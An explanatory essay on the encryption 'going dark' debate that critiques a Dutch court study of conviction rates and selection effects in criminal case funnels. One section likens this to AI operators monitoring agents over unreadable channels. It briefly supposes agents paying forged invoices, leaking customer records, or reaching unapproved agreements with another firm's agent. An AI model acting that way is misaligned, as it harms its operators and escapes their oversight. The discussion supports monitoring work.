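# Encrypted Channels, Conviction Rates and the Monitoring of AI Systems

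## The "going dark" debate and the question it raises for AI

Police and intelligence agencies use the term "going dark" to describe losing the ability to read a suspect's communications, even when a judge has authorised them to do so. The cause is usually encryption, which scrambles a message mathematically so that only someone with the right key can read it. The FBI was already forecasting this loss in 1992, and the argument has returned with each new generation of communication technology. It has mostly concerned phones, messaging apps and criminal cases. But companies now run AI systems that exchange messages with one another and with outside software, sometimes over channels the companies cannot read, and the people who must monitor those systems face a problem much like the one the police describe.

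### One message, from A to B

Suppose A sends B the word "Hello" through a messaging app. The message travels from A's phone to a nearby cell tower, then to the app company's servers, and then through another tower to B's phone. *What Should I Know About Encryption?*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, traces this route under different kinds of protection. Without encryption, every machine along the way can read the word.

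Transport encryption protects a message on its way to a server, which can then read it. A's phone scrambles "Hello" for the trip to the app company, so the cell tower and anyone listening on the network get gibberish. The company's server unscrambles the message, then scrambles it again for the trip to B. The company can therefore store the message, scan it for illegal content, or give it to the police when a court orders it to. Ordinary web traffic works the same way. An eavesdropper can see which site a person visits but not which page, while the site sees everything the visitor types into it.

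With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient hold the keys, so the service carrying the message cannot read it. When A sends B the message "Hello", A's app encrypts it with a key belonging to B, and EFF's *Communicating With Others* explains that only B's matching key can decrypt it. Signal and WhatsApp both work this way.

| Where the message is | No encryption | Transport encryption | End-to-end encryption |
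|---|---|---|---|
| A's phone | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| Cell towers and network | Readable | Unreadable | Unreadable |
| App company's server | Readable | Readable | Unreadable |
| B's phone | Readable | Readable | Readable |

An endpoint is a device or program where a message exists in readable form, before encryption or after decryption. The two phones are endpoints in every column of the table, so even end-to-end encryption does not protect against spyware on A's phone, a screenshot that B takes, or an unencrypted copy of the conversation in a cloud backup. Under transport encryption, the company's server is also an endpoint. It is not fully settled which machines should count as "ends". Knodel, Celi and colleagues proposed a common definition, in *Definition of End-to-end Encryption*, to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards,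 but the draft expired.

Neither kind of encryption hides all the metadata, meaning the facts about a communication other than its content, such as who contacted whom, when, from where and how much they sent. Metadata can be revealing even without the content. In one of EFF's examples, a phone company knows that someone called a suicide prevention hotline from the Golden Gate Bridge, though it never hears the call. Police use metadata too. *Going dark?* (Hartel and van Wegberg, 2022), a study of Dutch court judgments, describes a case involving phones that sent encrypted messages. Cell tower records proved that the phones of an offender and a co-offender had travelled together from Eindhoven to Amsterdam.

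### From wiretaps to default encryption

In 1992, the FBI's Advanced Telephony Unit warned that within three years no more than 40% of criminal wiretaps would be intelligible, and that in the worst case all of them might be useless. At the time, the police were worried about digital and wireless telephony as well as encryption, and Congress responded with the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), or CALEA. The act requires telephone carriers to be able to isolate one subscriber's communications and deliver them to the government under a court order, along with the information that identifies each call.

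CALEA does not authorize agencies to dictate how a company designs its equipment, and it exempts "information services". A carrier need not decrypt what a customer has encrypted unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt it. Regulators later extended the act to certain broadband and internet telephone providers, but it still did not cover most messaging services.

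The Clinton administration tried to deal with encryption more directly through the Clipper Chip. Built into a communications device, the chip would copy the key at the start of each encrypted session and send it to the government, which would hold it "in escrow" until a court authorised its use. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Law Enforcement and Technology*, the plan died after flaws were found that could let attackers breach the system and users switch off the escrow. Meanwhile, the government was treating strong encryption as a munition. When someone put the email encryption program PGP on the internet, federal investigators looked into whether its creator had exported arms without a licence, but the case ended without an indictment. By 2000, industry pressure, court rulings and looser rules in Europe had brought down the export controls.

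For the next fifteen years, encryption spread without blocking police access. *End-to-End Encryption and “Going Dark”* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a legal history by Peter Swire, Kenesa Ahmad and Michael Specter, who call roughly 2010 to 2015 a "golden age of surveillance". Transport encryption had become common, but cloud providers still held readable copies of what people wrote, which investigators could request with a court order.

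In October 2014 the FBI's director, James Comey, argued that this access was ending. Apple had just announced that its new operating system would encrypt the contents of many iPhones by default, and Google planned the same for Android, so neither company would be able to unlock a customer's phone. In *Going Dark*, Comey (2014) distinguished two problems, intercepting "data in motion", such as calls and live chats, and reading "data at rest" on a device. He asked for a law that would hold all communication providers to the same standard. The dispute drew wide press coverage in 2016, when Apple declined to help the FBI unlock the iPhone of one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. The FBI paid a specialist firm more than $1 million to unlock it. In April 2016 WhatsApp brought end-to-end encryption to over a billion users.

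The current round of the debate concerns encryption of that second sort, which a mass-market app switches on for everyone, so criminals get it without seeking it out. The debate is far from over. Mullin (2026), in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote*, warns that the US Congress may attach a bill affecting encrypted messaging to its annual defence legislation this month. In Britain, the civil-liberties group Liberty is challenging the system of secret orders that became public through one such order to Apple. Its campaign page, *Tell your MP*, gives 2027 as the expected date of the final hearing.

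### The police case and the critics' reply

In a joint declaration in April 2024, the European Police Chiefs wrote that end-to-end encryption by default undermines two abilities. The first is lawful access, the ability of authorities with legal permission to obtain readable communications or data. The second is the ability of platforms to notice and report crime on their own services, above all the exchange of child abuse images. The chiefs do not ask for an end to encryption. They say that technical solutions exist and that industry and governments need to be flexible about them.

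Comey's speech contains the fullest version of the argument about access. He said metadata can't replace content because it is incomplete and slow to obtain when lives are at stake. Cloud backups omit some of what is on a phone, he argued, and the people with the most to hide are the most likely to avoid them. He also argued that courts can't simply order suspects to give up their passcodes. Even where the law allowed it, a suspect in a child abuse case would rather spend 30 days in jail for contempt than hand over evidence that could bring a 30-year sentence.

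The statistical evidence is weaker than the reasoning. Comey recounted several grave cases, among them a murdered boy in Louisiana and a toddler beaten to death in Los Angeles, but investigators got the evidence in all of them, as the speech acknowledges. The cases show how much a phone can hold, but not how often police fail to read one. Wiretap statistics come closer to measuring that. The Congressional Research Service counts 2,101 wiretaps that US judges authorised in 2023. Officers met encryption in 472 of them and could not decrypt the content in 425, about a fifth of the total. That is a real loss of evidence, but the number of investigations that failed as a result is unknown, since officers may have had a seized phone, a witness or location records.

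Critics make two replies that people often conflate. The first is that the police have more information than ever. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, list what remains available when the police can't read messages: location records, device metadata, records of who knows whom, facial recognition, and content in cloud backups. Past predictions give this reply some support. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), a group of fifteen computer scientists and security specialists, recalled the 1992 forecast in *Keys Under Doormats* and observed that surveillance had become much more effective since. Zittrain, O'Brien and colleagues (2016), in *Don't Panic*, added that market forces would limit the spread of encryption, because many companies have commercial reasons to keep their customers' data readable.

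One weakness of this reply is that the surveillance boom of 2010 to 2015 depended on providers being able to read what they carried, which end-to-end encryption prevents. A large stock of data may also contain nothing about a particular crime. The reply barely addresses the chiefs' second complaint, because tower records will not reveal an abusive image that a platform can no longer detect. Matthew Olsen, a former head of the US National Counterterrorism Center who helped write *Don't Panic*, told an interviewer in The Cipher Brief's *Making Progress on the “Going Dark” Debate* that going dark "is a real problem".

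The critics also argued that a way in for investigators is a way in for others, an objection that would stand even if the police were right about every lost case. Comey had rejected the phrase "back door" and asked for a "front door", built in from the start and open to court orders. Abelson and colleagues answered that the name makes no difference to the engineering. Modern systems delete each key soon after use, so that a thief who steals one cannot unlock years of old messages. Guaranteed access would force designers to undo this. It would also add complexity, which makes security flaws more likely. Whoever held the access keys, whether a company or an agency, would become a major target, because one break-in would open everything. A company that builds in access for the British government will also find it hard to refuse the same access to China's.

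In a possible example since then, the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon "likely" entered US phone networks through the access that CALEA requires, according to ACT's *The UK's Revised Encryption Backdoor Demand Still Threatens U.S. Privacy and Security* (2025). ACT is an industry association with a stake in the outcome, and phone networks are not encrypted apps. Still, the Congressional Research Service, which has no such stake, reports that researchers have yet to demonstrate a backdoor that works only in lawful circumstances.

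### From offence to verdict

Neither side's preferred evidence is a count of the cases lost because of encryption. Following a case from beginning to end helps show why such a count is hard to get. An offence takes place, someone detects it, the police investigate, a prosecutor charges a suspect, and a court reaches a verdict. Cases drop out at every stage, so far fewer reach a verdict than begin with an offence. This sequence is called the case funnel.

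Encryption could hinder a criminal case at any stage. A platform that cannot scan messages may never detect the offence. Detectives with a wiretap may collect only scrambled data, and a prosecutor may decide against a charge because there is too little evidence. Only the last stage, the verdict, leaves a public record that outsiders can easily study. Hartel and van Wegberg, who used such records, point out that cases without enough evidence normally never reach a court. They asked the Netherlands Forensic Institute about those missing cases and learned that no public statistics exist. They found that the conviction rate, the share of defendants brought to judgment whom the court convicts, was about the same for defendants who had used end-to-end encryption as for those who had not.

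### The same problem for an AI operator

In AI, an agent is a model that runs in a loop so that it can take actions, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. It acts mostly through tool calls, which are structured requests to outside software, for example to search a database, run code or send an email. A manufacturer might have an agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads an invoice, makes a tool call to the accounting program to find the matching order, and makes another to the bank to send the money. If the amounts differ, it writes to the supplier's agent, and the two resolve the discrepancy. Each of these steps is again a message from A to B, although neither A nor B is a person.

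Such an agent has a developer and an operator. The developer trains the AI model and may also serve it to customers. The operator runs the system and is responsible for monitoring it. Here the manufacturer is the operator and an AI company is the developer, but a single firm can be both, as when an AI company uses its own model to work on its own code.

The operator has good reason to monitor its agent, which might pay a forged invoice, send customer records to a stranger, or agree with the supplier's agent on something that no human at either firm would have approved. Often the operator can read the agents' messages and look for signs of this. But encryption may prevent it from doing so, and some AI services already run in such a way that even the provider cannot read the conversation, as Christakis and Swire report of a chat mode that Meta announced in May 2026. The operator then has only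 any metadata from the channel and what it can observe at the endpoints it controls, which is roughly the position of a detective whose wiretap has captured messages he cannot read.

The results from the Dutch courts are encouraging for that detective. If unreadable channels have not lowered conviction rates, can an AI operator also rely on monitoring when it cannot read a channel?

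## What the Dutch court study measured and found

An operator deciding how far to rely on the Dutch result needs to know what the researchers counted. Hartel and van Wegberg, both at Delft University of Technology, published the final version of their study in *Crime Science* in 2023. They knew of no data that supported the warnings about going dark. They wanted to study police investigations too, but had access only to court judgments.

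The study's argument starts from an extreme case in which an encrypted message is the only evidence against a defendant. The court may see who received the message, but it can't read the content and will probably find the evidence inconclusive. Such a case either never reaches court or ends in an acquittal. Real cases may include other evidence, such as the location of the defendant's phone. But if encryption often left prosecutors short of proof at trial, courts should acquit a larger share of the defendants who used it.

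Hartel and van Wegberg asked to what extent police use their special investigative powers when offenders use end-to-end encryption, and to what extent courts acquit those offenders. They also asked to what extent unidentified accomplices turn up in investigations where the police had data from "criminal service providers", which are companies that sell encrypted phones to criminals.

### How the researchers chose the cases

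Dutch district courts handled about 504,000 criminal cases between 2015 and 2020 and put 49,790 judgments online. In *Investigating sentence severity with judicial open data*, an earlier study of sentencing, Hartel, van Wegberg and van Staalduinen (2022) excluded 23,186 entries that contained only basic details, such as the name of the court and the date, and 1,238 that concerned minors. That left 25,366 complete judgments concerning adults, about 5% of all the cases handled.

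The encryption study uses the same 25,366 judgments. Hartel and van Wegberg found 6,619 of them relevant and sorted these into three groups:

- In 439 judgments, the offender had used a PGP phone. This is an expensive handset that runs the PGP encryption program, with all non-essential hardware and software removed.
- In 2,390 judgments, the offender had used WhatsApp but not a PGP phone.
- In 3,790 judgments, which form the comparison group, the police had used their technical powers but the offender had not used end-to-end encryption.

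The groups were very unequal in size, which weakens some statistical tests, so the researchers kept all the PGP judgments and randomly sampled 437 from the WhatsApp group and 469 from the comparison group. This gave them 1,345 judgments in total.

The technical powers are tapping a phone or internet connection, reading the data on a seized phone, obtaining cell tower records to locate a phone, and hacking a suspect's device. Dutch police may use them only for serious offences and with permission from an examining magistrate. The results do not cover hacking. The police used it eight times in 2019, just after a new law allowed it, but the courts had not yet published any judgments from those cases.

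### The verdicts

Hartel and van Wegberg excluded 63 procedural judgments, such as rulings on extradition requests, from their comparison of verdicts. The verdicts in the other 1,282 judgments were as follows.

| Group | Convicted | Acquitted | Total | Acquittal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 405 | 22 | 427 | 5.2% |
| PGP phone | 397 | 28 | 425 | 6.6% |
| Comparison | 395 | 35 | 430 | 8.1% |
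| All | 1,197 | 85 | 1,282 | 6.6% |

Courts convicted more than nine in ten defendants in every group. They convicted encryption users slightly more often than the comparison group, the opposite of what the police argument implies.

The researchers used a chi-squared test to check whether differences of this size could be due to chance. The test assumes that all three groups share the same underlying acquittal rate. Across the whole sample that rate was 6.6%, so each group should contain about 28 acquittals. The actual numbers were 22, 28 and 35. The test adds up the gaps between actual and expected counts, scaled by the expected counts, and here the sum is 3.09. If the groups did share one rate, chance alone would produce a sum at least that large about 21% of the time (p = 0.213). That is well above the 1% threshold Hartel and van Wegberg had set, so the result is not statistically significant.

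The Dutch court study found no evidence in its data that encryption affects the outcome of a trial. Its explanation is that prosecutors usually have more evidence than the court needs to convict, so losing some of it rarely changes the verdict.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

A test like this can fail to find a difference because there is none or because the sample is too small to reveal one. A confidence interval helps to distinguish these cases by giving the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The study does not include one for the verdicts, but the table contains the numbers needed to calculate it.

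The acquittal rate was 1.6 percentage points lower for PGP users than for the comparison group. The standard error of this difference, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample, is about 1.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.5 points, either way, so PGP users' true acquittal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 points below the comparison group's to about 2 points above it. At the study's stricter standard, a 99% interval runs from about 6 points below to 3 above.

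The data are compatible with encryption having either no effect or a modest one. A rise of two percentage points in the acquittal rate would mean about eight more acquittals among the 425 defendants. That would be a real harm to the justice system, and this study could easily have failed to detect it.

Suppose that encryption raised the acquittal rate of PGP users, while the other two groups shared a rate of 7% or 8%. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 1% threshold, the rise would have to be about 6 to 7 points, which would nearly double the number of acquittals among PGP users. A test of the PGP group against the comparison group alone would be slightly less sensitive.

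Now that the results are in, the interval is a better guide than this calculation. It makes a doubling of acquittals look unlikely among the defendants in the sample, so it would be wrong to dismiss the finding as a null result from a small study. But the interval accounts only for chance. It is also a little too narrow, because it was calculated as if the verdicts were independent. The 439 PGP judgments come from 196 investigations, and defendants from the same investigation often face much of the same evidence.

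### More work for the police

Encryption might leave verdicts unchanged because the police work harder to make up for it. Hartel and van Wegberg found some support for this. Police used at least one technical power in 80.2% of the PGP judgments, compared with 59.5% of the WhatsApp judgments.

| Powers used | WhatsApp | PGP phone | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Wiretap only | 35.0% | 33.0% | 72.1% |
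| Seized phone read out, with or without a wiretap | 19.5% | 28.0% | 19.4% |
| Phone located, with or without the other powers | 5.0% | 19.1% | 8.5% |

The zero in the comparison group is there by design, since the researchers admitted only cases where police had used such powers. It means that the comparison group can't show how often police use them when there is no encryption. But it can show which ones they choose. Leaving out the judgments with no powers at all, police went beyond a wiretap in 59% of the PGP cases, 41% of the WhatsApp cases and 28% of the comparison cases. (Wiretaps still appear in PGP cases partly because someone with a PGP phone may own an ordinary phone as well.)

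This fits the researchers' explanation that police turn to the seized phone or to location records when a wiretap yields no content. Hartel and van Wegberg note that this takes up police time and ultimately costs the taxpayer money. However, the study can't separate the effect of encryption from that of the kind of crime. More than half of the PGP cases concerned drugs, and police might well track the phones of a drug network whether or not it used encryption.

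In their sentencing study, Hartel and colleagues found that offenders who used advanced technology, such as PGP phones, malware or Bitcoin, received prison sentences 95% longer on average than other offenders. Their regression allowed for the type and seriousness of the offence, the offender's record and several other factors. The researchers suspect that technology lets people commit crimes on a larger scale.

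### Accomplices whom nobody identified

A conviction can leave part of a crime unsolved. In one judgment, the court convicted a defendant who had always received orders from the same client through IronChat, an encrypted messaging service, but the client remained unknown and at large. Hartel and van Wegberg treated unidentified people like this client as a possible sign that encryption was hindering the police.

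Unknown people had played a criminal role in 120 of the 196 investigations behind the PGP judgments (61.2%). The researchers then asked whether such people were less common when police had obtained data from a criminal service provider, read the offender's PGP phone or seized its keys. They were more common, appearing in 51 of the 72 investigations with such data (70.8%) and 69 of the 124 without it (55.6%).

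The chi-squared test gives p = 0.035 for this difference. Many researchers use a threshold of 5%, and by that standard the result would count as significant. By the study's threshold of 1% it does not, so the authors reported no relationship. A strict threshold protects against false alarms, which is sensible when a researcher is running several tests. But it also makes it easier to conclude that nothing is going on. The gap is 15 points, and a 95% interval for it runs from about 2 to 29 points, so it seems premature to treat it as zero. (A caption in the published article gives a second p-value for the same table, below 0.001, attached to a measure of how strong the relationship is. That measure is computed directly from the chi-squared figure, so the second p-value looks like a mistake.)

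Even if the difference is real, captured data probably doesn't help accomplices to hide. Police may seek such data mainly when investigating large networks, which have more members to identify, or the captured messages may mention people the police would otherwise never have heard of. Hartel and van Wegberg took the frequent use of such data as a sign that the police had "pulled out all the stops" to find the unknown people.

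The larger problem is that every investigation in this test involved PGP phones, so the test can't show whether unknown accomplices are more common with encryption than without it, which is what the debate is about. In a draft from June 2022, Hartel and van Wegberg acknowledged that they could have counted unknown people in all three groups, and that doing so would have revealed more about the problem. They focused on the PGP group because it was the worst case for the police and because they wanted to examine captured data as a possible remedy.

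### Whether the groups are comparable

The verdict comparison depends on how well the groups match, and they differ in the types of crime involved by far more than chance could explain. Among the PGP judgments, 53.1% concerned drugs and 13.7% violence. Among the WhatsApp judgments, 9.4% concerned drugs and 41.6% violence. The comparison group was more mixed, with 14.7% drugs, 24.7% violence and 26.0% property offences.

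Some crimes are easier to prove than others, so the mix of offences in a group affects its acquittal rate. For example, courts might acquit 4% of drug defendants and 10% of violent ones when nobody uses encryption, and encryption might add 3 points to both rates. A group of encryption users made up mostly of drug defendants could then have a lower acquittal rate than a group of violent defendants who didn't use it, even though encryption had helped both types of defendant. The published article doesn't break verdicts down by offence, so readers can't check for this.

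The choice of comparison group causes another problem. The researchers included only cases where the police had used technical powers, which ensured that the police had put in some technical effort. But police don't use these powers at random. They may tap phones when the other evidence is thin, in which case the comparison group contains unusually difficult prosecutions, and its high acquittal rate would make the encryption users look easy to convict. The comparison cases may instead be easier to prosecute, since a successful wiretap is good evidence. The study offers no way to tell which effect is larger.

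The comparison group probably also included defendants who used encryption. The study relied on what the judgments recorded, and a court has no reason to mention a defendant's WhatsApp account if it played no part in the case. By 2020 many defendants must have had an encrypted app on their phones, yet only nine judgments mention Signal and two mention Telegram. If many people in the comparison group used encryption that the court didn't mention, the study was partly comparing encryption users with one another, which would shrink any difference between the groups.

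The WhatsApp group has a similar problem. The judgments begin in 2015, before WhatsApp introduced end-to-end encryption, and trials often take place years after the offence. Some of these cases may therefore concern messages that were not end-to-end encrypted. Offenders also use PGP phones to talk to accomplices, whereas they often use WhatsApp to talk to customers or victims, who may be willing to show the police their own phones. Encryption makes little difference in cases like the one described in one of the judgments, where four young adults fell ill from drugs after contacting a dealer on WhatsApp.

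### Mostly serious crimes

According to the study, Dutch courts publish judgments in cases that involve a crime against someone's life, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, or that the courts expect to interest the public. The published judgments are therefore not a random sample. The average prison sentence in the study's sample was 42.7 months, more than ten times the national average of four months.

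Police devote more people and money to a murder or a drug network than to a minor theft, and are more likely to find several kinds of evidence. That makes it easier for a prosecution to succeed without some of the messages. In a smaller case, a few messages might be most of the prosecutor's evidence. The study therefore shows little about ordinary crime, and Hartel and van Wegberg add that their data may not represent other countries either.

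The judgments in the study are unusual even among published judgments. Courts acquitted in 10.2% of the full set of 25,366, but in only 6.3% of the sample of 1,345, counting procedural judgments in both cases. The authors do not explain the gap. Perhaps a court that acquits has less reason to describe the defendant's phone or the methods that the police used, so a short acquittal might not enter any of the three groups. If encryption had contributed to such an acquittal, the study would miss a case it was meant to find.

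An acquittal is an imperfect sign of encryption's effects. In an example from the 2022 draft, a court acquitted a defendant because the only evidence was objects the police had found after entering the home unlawfully, and the court couldn't use them. The study also records only whether a court convicted or acquitted, so its data don't show when a prosecutor settled for a lesser charge because the messages that would have proved a more serious one were unreadable.

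In the sentencing study, Hartel and colleagues warned that publishing only some judgments may give "a distorted picture of crime". They recommended that courts either publish a random selection or state why they chose each judgment. They also found that a computer program could read the judgments reliably. It had recorded the court's decision correctly in 273 of the 275 randomly selected judgments they checked by hand. Unpublished judgments are therefore a much bigger concern than errors by the program.

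### How often the police already had the messages

In some of the PGP investigations, the police had gained access to the messages by the time of the trial, either by obtaining data from the companies that ran the phone networks, for example by seizing their servers, or by getting into the offender's own phone. A conviction in such a case shows that police can sometimes defeat encryption, but it doesn't show that they can build a case without the messages.

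The published article contains two incompatible figures for how often police used server or phone data from criminal service providers. The figure is 83.3% of the 196 investigations in the description of the data, but 36.7% in the results. Both figures were already in the 2022 draft, and Hartel and van Wegberg do not reconcile them in the final version.

The lower figure is better supported. It corresponds to 72 of the 196 investigations, and these 72 appear in the table on unknown accomplices, where the rows and columns add up correctly. The higher figure cannot be a share of 196, because 163 investigations would be 83.2% and 164 would be 83.7%. It doesn't fit the 439 judgments either. It may be left over from an earlier count or a different definition, but nothing in the article indicates where it came from.

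The discrepancy affects how to interpret the conviction rate. If police had captured data in only 36.7% of the investigations, nearly two-thirds led to a trial without it. Since courts convicted 93.4% of all PGP defendants, many of those convictions must have rested on other evidence, which supports the view that prosecutors can win cases when messages stay unreadable. If the true figure is 83.3%, the high conviction rate mostly reflects cases in which police had captured data.

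An AI operator would most like to know the conviction rate for defendants whose messages remained unreadable. Hartel and van Wegberg recorded the verdict in each judgment and whether police had captured data in each investigation, but they did not report the two together. The judgments are public, so anyone who linked each one to its investigation could work out the rate.

### What the authors concluded, and what came after

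In an earlier draft of their article, Hartel and van Wegberg wrote that they had shown that law enforcement in a democracy with enough checks and balances can do its work "without legislation that breaks encryption". In the published version, they make this claim only about the courts and say their data are inconclusive about the police. They say the most important limitation is that they don't know when special powers failed to produce enough evidence for a case, because that information is confidential.

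The researchers still advise governments against putting a back door into every encrypted application, and recommend monitoring criminal service providers instead. They base this advice mainly on arguments separate from the study's figures, such as the difficulty of managing access for every country and the likelihood that well-funded criminals would build their own systems.

No one appears to have published a direct replication. The nearest work is *De rol van encryptie in de opsporing* ("The role of encryption in criminal investigation"), a study of police work that another Dutch group, Jansen, Westers and colleagues (2023), conducted for the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry. Van Wegberg sat on the committee that supervised it, so it was not wholly separate from the court study. Several of the same researchers also wrote about encryption in criminal cases in "From code to courtroom",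 a chapter of *Legal and Ethical Issues in Digital Policing*.

A repeat of the court study today would have more published judgments to analyse. Jongeneel (2025), in *Meer, maar zeker niet alles* ("More, but certainly not everything"), reports that Dutch courts of all kinds published about 13% of their fully reasoned judgments in 2024. They aim to publish all of these by 2031 unless there is a strong reason not to. Jongeneel, a senior judge in Amsterdam, notes that analysing only some of the judgments gives less reliable results than analysing all of them. Full publication would remove much of the bias towards serious and newsworthy cases and provide enough defendants to detect a much smaller effect. But the courts do not plan to publish the brief records of oral verdicts that single judges give in many minor criminal cases.

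## Why a steady conviction rate can hide lost cases

Even if Dutch courts published every judgment, researchers would still miss any case that encryption had stopped before trial. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the thing researchers are studying affects which cases they can see.

### The funnel as an equation

If each offence has one offender, the number of convictions is the product of four factors:

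convictions = offences × share detected × share charged × conviction rate

The share detected is the proportion of offences that the police find out about. The share charged is the proportion of detected offences for which a prosecutor brings a charge, so it depends on both the investigation and the decision to prosecute. The figures below are invented.

| | Offences | Detected | Charged | Convicted | Conviction rate |
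|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without encryption | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | 184 | 92% |
| With encryption | 1,000 | 250 | 100 | 92 | 92% |

Encryption reduces the share detected from 40% to 25% and the share charged from 50% to 40%. Together these changes halve the number of convictions, yet the conviction rate is 92% in both rows.

A researcher who has only court judgments can calculate the last factor and none of the others. The researcher could infer the loss from the smaller number of judgments in the second row only by knowing how many offences were committed in each case. Nobody knows how many crimes the owners of PGP phones committed, so the judgments that Hartel and van Wegberg found could cover most of them or a tiny fraction.

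### Why prosecutors' choices keep the rate steady

If prosecutors bring charges only when the evidence is strong enough, the conviction rate should stay roughly level. The identical rates in the two rows are therefore less contrived than they may look.

Suppose prosecutors charge only when they put the chance of conviction at 80% or more, and their estimates are accurate. The 200 charged cases in the first row might be 100 strong ones, with a 96% chance of conviction, and 100 adequate ones, with an 88% chance. That gives 96 + 88 = 184 convictions, a rate of 92%. Now suppose encryption deprives the police of some evidence but doesn't affect detection. Half of the strong cases become adequate, and all the originally adequate cases drop to a 60% chance. Prosecutors now charge 50 strong cases and 50 adequate ones, and courts convict in 48 + 44 = 92 of them. The conviction rate is still 92%, but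 the number of convictions has halved.

If the prosecutors had charged all 200 cases anyway, they would have won 152, and court data would have shown the damage as a fall in the conviction rate to 76%. But as long as prosecutors keep to their threshold and judge cases accurately, the rate can't fall below 80%, however much evidence encryption takes away.

Prosecutors do seem to select cases in this way. Rasmusen, Raghav and Ramseyer (2009), in *Convictions versus Conviction Rates*, point out that a prosecutor who brings only the strongest cases will have a high conviction rate, so the rate is a poor measure of competence. Japan is an extreme example, with a rate above 99%. Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2000), in *Why Is the Japanese Conviction Rate So High?*, attribute this at least partly to prosecutors with small budgets, who bring only the clearest cases. Another possible explanation is that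 Japanese judges convict to protect their careers. Among the 321 judges whose careers they examined, those who acquitted did fare worse afterwards, except when they acquitted because the prosecutors had charged the wrong person.

American prosecutors may also have a personal interest in their conviction rates. Mongrain and Roberts (2009), in *Plea bargaining with budgetary constraints*, quote a remark from 1928 that this ratio means as much to a district attorney as "a batting average means to a baseball player". They also cite a study in which the later careers of federal prosecutors depended on the total prison time they had secured rather than on their conviction rates, so the incentive may not be universal. The threshold argument requires only that prosecutors, whatever their motive, drop cases they expect to lose, a practice Hartel and van Wegberg describe as normal in the Netherlands.

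*Coordinated Justice* (Clark, 2026) models how police and prosecutors respond to each other. In the model, prosecutors who demand stronger evidence charge fewer cases, but the conviction rate among those they charge doesn't fall. Encryption weakens the evidence while the standard stays the same, and cases near the threshold again go uncharged. Police in the model also anticipate prosecutors' decisions and shift their effort to crimes for which they can produce strong files. A detective who expects the messages to be unreadable might therefore never open an investigation, and no prosecutor would see the case.

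The conviction rate may not stay perfectly level, because prosecutors sometimes misjudge a case. Suppose the police put together strong-looking files in 400 provable cases and 20 unprovable ones. Prosecutors charge all 420, and courts convict in the 400 provable cases, a rate of 95%. If encryption halves the number of strong files in provable cases but leaves the 20 misleading ones, courts convict in 200 of 220 cases, or 91%. If it halves both kinds, the rate stays at 95%. The number of convictions could therefore halve while the conviction rate falls by four points or stays the same.

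### What happened to cases that missed trial

Researchers can seldom find out how the missing cases would have ended, but thirteenth-century England is an exception. Victims could prosecute crimes privately and then settle with the accused. Later in the century, judges stopped respecting these settlements and asked juries for verdicts in those cases too. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, report that juries found defendants guilty in 82% of the cases that the parties had fought out and 37% of those they had settled. The conviction rate in the fought cases would therefore have been a poor guide to the settled ones.

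The filter can also work the other way. Klerman and Lee describe a study in which experts reviewed the files of American medical malpractice claims, including those that had settled. Of the claims involving a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those without one. Strong claims tended to settle, so a disproportionate number of the claims that went to trial were weak. These are civil cases, in which either side can offer to settle, whereas in a criminal system the prosecutor decides whom to charge. But they show that the direction of the selection effect depends on who selects the cases and why.

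### Fewer rape convictions at a higher rate

Recent rape prosecutions in England and Wales show how far the conviction rate and the number of convictions can diverge. The counts below come from Rape Crisis England & Wales' *Rape convictions fall to record low in England and Wales*, and the conviction rates in the last column are calculated from them.

| Year | Rapes recorded by police | Prosecutions | Convictions | Conviction rate |
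|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 41,616 | 5,190 | 2,991 | 57.6% |
| 2019–20 | 55,130 | 2,102 | 1,439 | 68.5% |

The conviction rate rose by 11 points while the number of convictions fell by more than half. (The prosecutions in a given year often concern rapes recorded earlier, and some convictions are for lesser offences.) Most of the loss occurred before trial. According to the Ministry of Justice's *The end-to-end rape review report on findings and actions* (2021), 13% of the adult rape cases that police closed in 2015–16 ended in a charge, compared with 3% in 2019–20.

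The main suspected cause here was phone evidence, not encryption. In *R v Allan*, the prosecution dropped the case during the trial after messages emerged that undermined the complainant's account. The Ministry of Justice and Home Office's research report for the *End to end Rape Review* (2021) found that the number of charges fell sharply after this case. The fall remained when the researchers allowed for the victim's age and sex, the police force and delays in reporting. It was smaller for offences against children under 13 and for offences reported long afterwards, which usually involve less digital evidence. This supports the view that closer scrutiny of phones was reducing charges, although other things may have changed at about the same time.

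Campaigners and prosecutors disagreed about the explanation. The World Economic Forum's *Outcry as only 3% of rape cases result in a conviction* (2019) reports that campaigners accused prosecutors of dropping cases in which juries were less likely to convict, which would amount to raising the threshold. The Director of Public Prosecutions denied this. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) said that it was receiving fewer cases from the police and that the growing volume of digital evidence was slowing cases down.

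The trend has since reversed. The CPS's *Number of rape suspects charged reaches 20-year high, new data reveals* (2026) gives 5,628 charges and about 2,900 convictions for 2025–26, roughly double the convictions of 2019–20. Yet the conviction rate was only 59.0% in the last quarter of that year, according to the CPS's quarterly data summary. The rate moved in the opposite direction to the number of convictions during both the collapse and the recovery, so it would have misled anyone who used it to judge the system.

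### Other worlds with the same verdicts

The Dutch verdicts are consistent with encryption preventing many convictions, but they are equally consistent with it preventing fewer or none. It would prevent none if, whenever the police couldn't read a message, they found a witness, a location record or a seized phone that served just as well. The first row of the invented table would then describe both groups, with 184 convictions each.

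Encryption might even lead to more convictions. People who trust an encrypted phone may write openly about their crimes. If the police then get into the phone company's server, as they did with EncroChat, they obtain written evidence against many people at once, some of it about crimes nobody had reported. Suppose this raises the number of detected offences from 400 to 500 and the number of charges from 200 to 300, and that courts convict 276 defendants. The conviction rate is still 92%, although there are 50% more convictions. The charging threshold helps to keep the rate steady here too, because the captured messages make some cases that were too weak to charge just strong enough.

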